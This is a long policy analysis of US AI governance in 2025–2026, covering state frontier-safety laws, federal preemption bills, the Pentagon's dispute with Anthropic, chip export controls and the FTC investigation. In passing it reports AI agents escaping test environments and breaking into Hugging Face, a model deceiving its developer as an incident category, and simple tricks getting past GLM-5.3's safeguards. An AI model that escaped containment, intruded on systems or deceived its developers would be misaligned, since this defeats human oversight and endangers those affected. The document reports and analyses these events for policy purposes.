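States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to S&P Global, citing the tracking firm Multistate.ai. Legislators, including Republicans, introduced more bills in 2026 than in 2025. Most concern particular uses of AI, such as chatbots that talk to children or software that screens job applicants. State attorneys general can also use older laws, as several have done in lawsuits over chatbots.

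Only a few state laws deal with how developers build and test frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump's order. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Developers above the same thresholds |
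| Plans | Publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and follow it | Much the same |
| New models | Publish a report at or before release | Much the same |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report to the state within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
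| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

The computing threshold is the one Biden used in the reporting rule that Trump revoked. Some of SB 53, including part of the report on each new model, also applies to developers with less revenue. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One example is a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The law also protects employees who report such dangers, and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

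These laws leave much to the companies' discretion. A developer writes its own safety framework, which no state official has to approve, and no official can stop a release because the framework is weak. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban before signing, and the final text is close to California's.

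Still, the state laws create legal consequences for a company that breaks its commitments. California's attorney general can sue a developer that ignores its own controls, which would carry no penalty under the White House Accord. SB 53 also restores some of the public reporting that the companies promised Biden and that the accord omits.

California's incident-reporting rules are narrow. They cover a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. They would probably not require a report of the hypothetical break-in at a hospital supplier unless someone was harmed. The federal guidance from October is broader but voluntary.

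Illinois may require developers to hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own policies. By June its legislature had passed the bill almost unanimously and sent it to Governor JB Pritzker. Its sponsor, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, was not worried by the December order, telling the Associated Press that Illinois is "pretty independent."

### A national rule in exchange for preemption

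In March 2026, the administration published its legislative proposals as a "national policy framework". It asked Congress to override state laws that conflicted with its approach, leave the development of AI models to the federal government, and stop states from punishing developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. It also asked Congress to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. But it opposed creating a new federal AI regulator and proposed no binding safety test for frontier models, so states would have lost laws like SB 53 without getting a federal equivalent.

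On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks covering catastrophic risk, the security of model weights and the dangers of models used internally. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Large developers would also face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

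The federal duties closely follow the state laws they would replace, including the revenue threshold and the definition of a catastrophe. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. Some other state laws would lose their force without a federal replacement, such as California's requirement to publish summaries of the data used to train a model.

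On paper, the draft asked more of frontier developers than SB 53 does. Safety groups still objected, mainly because it would limit what states could do later. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. If a new danger appeared in the second year, a state would have to wait for Congress to act. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but argued that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts.

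House Democrats opposed the draft within hours, although three of its six sponsors were Democrats. Labour unions and consumer groups opposed it too, and the Associated Press reported "withering criticism" from important members of both parties. For anyone who shares the December order's preference for a "minimally burdensome" standard, compulsory audits and daily fines are a lot to accept in exchange for a three-year pause.

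Obernolte and Trahan returned on 23 July with a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would set national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with more duties for larger developers. Neither chamber had passed it by early December.

### Bills that would make safety reviews mandatory

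Other members of Congress want the government itself to check models or shut them down. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a bipartisan group proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). In September Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, prepared another "kill switch" bill. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on a third bill. Senators expected none of the September bills to move (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

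A proposal under negotiation in the Senate that month was potentially more important, because it combined real federal power with preemption and, if passed, would end the most important form of deference. AI companies would owe the public a duty of care, meaning they would have to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof that they were doing so, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. The government could also block unsafe models, and the law would preempt state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

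By 29 September the Senate's main bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. He said that they had no agreement, that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session after the election, and that he was "frustrated by that" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

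The same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. The bill would make safety reviews mandatory. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The objection doesn't show how the Senate would have voted. Senators usually reserve unanimous consent for uncontroversial bills, and Warner must have expected an objection to this one.

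Six companies signed the accord at the White House a few hours later. Attorney General Todd Blanche had also just rejected new AI laws, saying "we don't need it" and arguing that existing law was enough (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*). In November the Justice Department acted on that view by creating a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI, separate from the task force that challenges state laws. Prosecutors can use existing statutes to punish fraud or hacking, but none of these statutes requires a developer to test a model before releasing it.

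### One national rule or many state rules?

The administration's first argument for a single national rule is the cost of compliance. Developers sell the same model in every state, and Trump warned in his December order that 50 different regimes would be hardest on start-ups. This concern is fair for rules on hiring software or chatbots, which can apply to small firms, but it is much less convincing for the frontier safety laws, whose main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. New York also rewrote its law to resemble California's, so a company that complies with California's law has already done most of what New York requires.

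A better argument is that one state shouldn't set rules for the whole country. In a letter reported by S&P Global, two House Republicans complained that the RAISE Act made New York a "de facto national regulator". Developers are unlikely to build a separate model for New York, so people in Texas could end up living with rules made by legislators they cannot vote out. The national government also has knowledge that the states lack. For example, the NSA can run classified tests of a model's ability to hack, which California's emergency office can't do.

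These are good reasons for Congress to write a national rule, but they do not justify blocking state laws before it has written one. If the NSA's tests are better than any a state could run, Congress could make them compulsory. Under present policy, a company can decline the government's review, and the states would also lose their laws.

The main argument for state action is that states have moved faster than Congress. SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, while Congress has produced only drafts. Carson describes state legislators as a backstop on technology for two decades. States can also try different rules and copy the ones that work, as New York did with California's and Illinois did with both states'. An obvious objection is that state laws are weak where it matters most, since none gives an official the power to stop a dangerous release. A patchwork of reporting rules might also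 make Congress feel that someone else is dealing with the problem.

There is little sign of that so far. On 24 September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general, whose offices enforce state laws, urged Congress to set up a comprehensive framework immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026)). A strong federal law is compatible with state enforcement if it sets minimum requirements. House plans reported in November would do this and keep stronger state laws. Companies would not get the uniformity they want, because California could still add requirements, but the law would cover states that have no frontier law, and Congress could act without first agreeing on a limit to what states may require.

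### After the midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in the elections of 3 November (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*) and will take over in January 2027. Cruz will then lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, and with it control over which AI bills the committee considers. All unfinished proposals expire when the old Congress ends on 3 January, including the FRONTIER Act, Warner's bill and proposals on other AI questions, such as requiring companies to report job losses. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

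The change makes broad preemption much less likely. In 2025 Republicans could put a moratorium in a budget bill that needed no Democratic votes. From January they will need Democratic support even to bring a moratorium to a vote, and many Democrats will ask for binding federal rules in exchange.

Such rules will still be hard to pass. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto any that pass. Democrats would need many Republicans to override a veto, so a licensing law or a mandatory review probably requires his consent. He said in November that he didn't mind guardrails, but he has not endorsed any of these bills.

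Committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which Trump cannot veto. They might start with the unpublished framework for reviewing new models, though the administration could resist by pointing out that parts of it are classified. If neither party can pass its preferred law, the states will continue to regulate AI, and New York's act will join California's in force on 1 January.

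## Where does the administration overrule the companies?

The administration overrules AI companies mostly when it buys their products or when another country might get hold of their technology. Its policy is fairly hands-off on safety testing, but not on military AI, chip exports or political bias. It has also used its powers to strike deals with individual companies, so it can be hard to distinguish policy from bargaining.

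The export letter that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 was one such case. The other main ones are these:

| Case | Legal tool | Government's aim | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias in AI models | Conditions on federal purchases | Keep ideology out of models that agencies use | In force |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | Two laws on supply chain security and a presidential directive | Use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose | One court set most sanctions aside; another upheld the Pentagon's exclusion |
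| AI chips for China | Export licences | Restrict the best chips and take a share of other sales | Congress is close to voting on tighter controls |
| Intel | Federal grants | Own part of a subsidised chipmaker | Government took about 10% in August 2025 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and METR | Consumer protection law | Look for harm to consumers | Under investigation |

### Political bias in models the government buys

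Trump's order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles:

- Truth-seeking: a model should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or conflicting.
- Ideological neutrality: a developer should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

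The order singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology to keep out. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders.

In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. A vendor must provide its acceptable-use policy, a technical description of the model and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies can ask for more, such as the standing instructions a company gives its model. A company that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and may have to pay for removing its model. The White House made a similar promise about military and intelligence systems in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

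This gives agencies less control than the order's title suggests. The developer writes most of the documents used to judge its compliance. It breaks the neutrality rule only if it deliberately built in a bias, which an agency would struggle to prove. Companies have mostly cooperated. OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of their models' political even-handedness in autumn 2025, although they had commercial reasons to do that anyway.

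Critics also doubted that the government would apply the order evenly. In September 2025 its purchasing agency agreed to offer Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI, to other agencies, about two months after Grok praised Hitler in public posts. Advocacy groups led by Public Citizen had already asked the budget office to bar Grok under the order.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government's most serious conflict with an AI company was over safety limits that the company wanted to keep. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses".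 Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also thought existing law did not account for how much AI could learn about Americans from their data. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

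The Pentagon held that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Emil Michael, its technology chief, also feared that Anthropic might make Claude stop working during an operation. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

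On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new terms. If Amodei refused, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential.

After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even work unrelated to defence. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Croxton (2026) noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. Anthropic estimated that the sanctions could cost it billions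 of dollars in revenue in 2026.

#### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the sanctions in March and on 27 August ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public.

Lin also held that the designation went beyond the older statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system. Anthropic cannot reach or alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin's ruling stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's ban and removed Hegseth's ban on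 contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one against Anthropic on 25 September. The case concerned a separate exclusion under a 2018 procurement law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work. The majority held that Anthropic's motive didn't matter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic may not be able to alter an installed model, but it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot use old versions for ever. The majority also rejected the free speech claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

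Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the statute lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she thought it covered deliberate, deceptive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its own restrictions.

Under the two rulings, civilian agencies can buy from Anthropic and military contractors can use Claude for unrelated work, but the Pentagon's own exclusion of the company stands. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which also lists outside briefs supporting Anthropic from retired officers, technology trade groups, and employees of OpenAI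 and Google. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon is reasonably concerned about depending on a supplier's permission during an operation. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to Trump, that Lin gave too little weight to that uncertainty. But the Pentagon could have removed the uncertainty by ending the contract, and Amodei had offered to help it do so. Banning contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic did nothing more to protect an operation.

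The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to every other developer, because they all train new versions of their models. Henderson warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

### Chip exports

A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and Russia remained barred from buying them. The rule would also have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. Trump's Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025, calling it too complex and bureaucratic.

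The older export controls on China remained, but Trump began to negotiate over them. In April 2025 Commerce told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to fit earlier limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump, and in July the administration agreed to grant licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. Trump said he had first asked Huang for 20%. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a 25% share.

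The payments are legally questionable because the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. For the H200, the administration tried to avoid these restrictions by imposing a 25% tariff on chips that enter the United States from Taiwan before going on to China. Nvidia and AMD had little reason to sue over a deal that reopened a large market to them.

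The payments are also hard to explain on security grounds, since taking a share of the price doesn't control how a Chinese buyer uses a chip. Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which would justify the sales but not the payments.

Policy has tightened since a scandal over Nvidia's compliance with export controls. On 16 November 2026, Commerce released an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public comments on it. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal and described Huang as Nvidia's former chief executive. *Nvidia* (Stuttaford, 2026) reported that the government wants to limit both Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips and their access to smuggled ones. Remote use matters because a Chinese developer can rent computing time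 on chips in another country without importing any.

Congress wants to go further. Its negotiators have added three measures to the annual defence bill:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and let Congress review some export licences. Blackwell is a generation ahead of the H200, which Commerce could still license case by case.
- The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sold abroad to include a way of detecting whether someone has diverted them.
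- The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and press allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to do the same.

Beijing denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the measures (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). The lobbying failed in Congress. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker who needed to approve the plan, did so on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

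A hearing with Huang then increased support for the package, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Nvidia says it has always followed the export rules and has found no diverted chips. Negotiators had settled the text by 9 December, but it still needed votes in both chambers and Trump's signature, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *美国加强芯片出口管制 Nvidia面临新挑战* (2026).

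### The government's stake in Intel

On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign because of his ties to Chinese companies. Tan visited the White House four days later. On 22 August Intel announced that the government would take about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, all of it from grants the government had already awarded but not yet paid.

The administration wanted taxpayers to share in any profit from a company they were subsidising. Intel agreed to give the government shares, though it warned investors that this might hurt its sales abroad. Most of the money came from the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that provides grants and loans for chipmaking. Lawyers disagree about whether the law lets the government take shares. In December 2025 the Commerce Department also agreed to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up developing lasers for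 chipmaking, in return for a stake.

The Intel deal gives officials little formal control, because the government has no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most matters. But the government now has a financial interest in Intel while it decides where Intel's competitors can sell. It could have made the grants conditional on more investment in American factories without creating that conflict of interest.

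### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

On 30 September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). The news came a day after the White House Accord (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who now also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, had attended the signing.

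The commission had opened its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), so the change of policy was less sudden than the timing suggests. The commission is using its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. It can demand documents, and its investigations can lead to civil penalties. In early October Stan reported that the case concerned AI agents that had escaped their test environments, and that formal demands would follow within weeks.

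Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The law on unfair and deceptive practices generally doesn't apply to genuine nonprofits, so METR may be more useful to the commission as a source of evidence than as a target. Even so, an evaluator that expects legal demands for its files might become more careful about what it writes down or agrees to examine. That would be a poor result for an administration that relies on outside auditors to check these companies.

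### Control by subject, or bargaining by company?

The administration may defer to companies on safety but keep control of security, trade and ideology. That would explain the bias order, the military dispute and most of the chip controls. None of the measures set a general safety standard for frontier models or required testing, and the Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping limits that the company defended partly on safety grounds.

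The trade commission's investigation and the June export letter fit this explanation less well. The investigation began with failures to control AI agents, and the letter apparently followed the discovery of a way around a model's safeguards. The H200 sales are also hard to explain this way, since a government that put security first would not usually sell China a stronger chip in return for a share of the price.

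Another explanation is that officials bargain case by case and treat some firms better than others. Tan reached a deal 15 days after a demand for his resignation. Nvidia negotiated a lower price for its licences. Michael kept negotiating with Anthropic after the Pentagon had labelled the company a risk, and by April the NSA had reportedly begun using Anthropic's Mythos model. In September a Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company.

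But few firms have stayed in or out of favour for long. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, then had to slow a release at the government's request in June and now faces the trade commission. Anthropic signed the White House Accord four days after losing its appeal. Some demands applied to all companies. In January 2026, before the dispute came to a head, Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" terms for all Pentagon AI contracts, and the bias order covers every vendor.

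The first explanation better predicts which subjects the government will take up, and the second better predicts how a dispute will end. Bargaining matters most in the chip industry, where the government could trade licences and grants it had not yet paid for money and shares. The defence bill would leave less room for such deals. If Trump signs it, for at least 18 months Nvidia could not obtain permission to sell Blackwell chips to China by offering the government any share of the revenue.

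## Would binding rules do more harm than good?

Defenders of the administration's approach make four main arguments for leaving the safety of frontier models to their developers: binding rules would let China take the lead, go out of date, protect large firms from small ones and put economic growth at risk. These are all real concerns, but the amount of harm depends on the rule. A duty to publish safety plans and hire auditors would do little harm in any of these ways, while a licence that took months to obtain could do a lot.

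### Would rules let China take the lead?

On 29 September Trump described AI as a race between the United States and China with a winner, a loser and no "second place", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). As a case against regulation, this has three premises:

1. China is close enough behind that a slowdown could cost the United States its lead.
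2. Binding safety rules would cause a slowdown of that size.
3. Losing the lead would be more dangerous than doing without the rules.

#### The size of the lead

Most measures put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many tests into one index, while CAISI (2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own set of tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) estimate the gap only for hacking, and compare closed models with the best open-weight ones, which are currently Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a lower estimate from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

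| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall ability since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | Overall ability, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's report | Open-weight models, September 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Hacking, autumn 2026 | 6–7 months |

In December, AISI judged that the gap was broadly unchanged. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released for download in November, performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June.

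A lead of a few months can matter a great deal on the hardest tasks. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google Chrome. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Comparisons of released models also leave out those that companies have held back, such as Anthropic's in November, so the lead inside the laboratories may be longer.

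The United States also has far more computing power than China. It has about 75% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%, according to a UN scientific panel cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that the gap between US and Chinese models could grow to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

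The first premise is therefore partly right. The US lead is short enough to lose, but the United States has five times China's computing power, so a delay of a few weeks is unlikely to erase it. Trump said on 29 September that "we're leading by a lot". If that is true, there is more room for rules.

#### The cost of complying

The financial cost of binding rules is probably the smaller harm. If the six companies that signed the White House Accord each spent $100 million a year on extra safety staff, auditors and reports, their combined bill would be $600 million. That is less than 0.1% of American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them, which the Harvard economist Jason Furman puts at about $840 billion a year in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026).

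Delay could do more harm. If every American frontier model had to wait 30 days for a government review, a seven-month lead in released models would shrink to about six months. It would shrink no further, because developers could train the next model during the review. A 90-day review, the maximum in the draft order that Trump shelved in May, would take three months off the lead. A rule that interrupted training would be worse, because each interruption would also delay every later model. A review would have the same effect if it kept a company's engineers from using a new model that they relied on to build the next one.

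Chinese developers face rules too. Since August 2023, China has required many companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering a chatbot to the public. These checks have not left Chinese developers years behind their American competitors, but they mostly concern political content, so they are a poor guide to American safety law.

The lack of settled rules also does harm. Former Commerce Department top lawyer Cameron Kerry, who co-wrote the Brookings briefing on the summer's summits, argued in July that the embargo on Anthropic's models had damaged the administration's own hopes of exporting American AI. A published procedure might have delayed those models, but customers would have known what to expect.

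#### Does leading make the country safer?

The American lead clearly helped in spring 2026. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to trusted security teams, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). About five months later, the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) had a model that could build complete cyberattacks on its own too. Anyone can download that model, GLM-5.3, and simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far.

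The lead was useful because a company spent those five months helping others repair their software. If it had used the time only to sell a better product, banks and hospitals would have been just as exposed when GLM-5.3 arrived. A law could require companies to give defenders this kind of early access, so on this point a rule might make the lead more valuable.

In late September and early October, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. Staying ahead of China would not have prevented these breaches, because an attacker doesn't need the best model. Public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attribute the breaches to an attacker using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

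The third premise is more plausible if the first country to build superintelligence might gain an advantage so large that its rivals could never catch up, because then even a month could be decisive. But in that case the safety of the winning model would matter more than anything else, because there might be no chance to correct a mistake. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, told Rugaber and colleagues that the race is leading developers to make unsafe decisions while the public bears the consequences. He wants legal liability and regulation. Supporters of the race can reply that an American law would not slow Chinese developers. That is a good reason to seek an agreement with China as well, though compliance would be hard to verify.

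The two governments have taken a small step in that direction. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, both announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that they had also scheduled a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits for November. The published text in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) doesn't limit what either country may build. The American version calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese version uses the term "AI". Trump was lukewarm about cooperation three days later, telling reporters, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

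#### American companies and Chinese models

China also competes on price. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report's examples were the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and inventory work, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

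The chairs found that these models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that no American open-weight model matches their price and performance. They compared the situation to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. An AI model could be harder to remove, because a company can modify it, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from. Williams (2026) raised a related worry in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the US, having bet on frontier models, could be losing ground to cheaper open ones.

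American companies chose these models when no federal safety rule burdened American developers, which weakens the case against such rules. Future rules could still make things worse by discouraging American developers from releasing open models, which they cannot monitor or recall. Congress could reduce that risk by funding open models and having them tested before release.

The two Republican chairs themselves proposed more regulation, and they see competition with China as a reason for some binding rules. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, a list of the AI components inside each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

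### Would the rules go out of date?

Scott Kupor, one of the Super Intelligence Force's leaders, told Curi that the worst response would be to build a regulatory scheme on today's knowledge and have it produce "unintended consequences". This argument assumes that AI changes faster than Congress can amend a law, so a rule written now will soon require the wrong thing, and that a wrong rule does more harm than no rule. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California who spoke sympathetically about the accord, told Rugaber and colleagues that companies also need room to innovate in safety methods. A law that required today's best test could keep them from replacing it with a better one.

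The thresholds in existing laws support Kupor's argument. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ computing operations to train, which is below the 10²⁶ threshold in the California and New York laws, though the group calls this figure speculative. Developers also keep getting more from the same amount of computing. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about a fifth as much computing as the original GPT-4, yet it scored 139 on the group's index, compared with 126 for GPT-4.

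Europe has had similar trouble. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators later had to add rules for general-purpose models. In 2026 the EU postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, as Tanner and colleagues note.

Kupor's argument is weaker against laws that set a duty and leave the methods to a regulator or the company. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. Inspectors can apply that duty to machines that did not exist in 1970. The duty in September's Senate proposal, to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, would have worked similarly. California's SB 53 also leaves the methods to developers, and it requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year.

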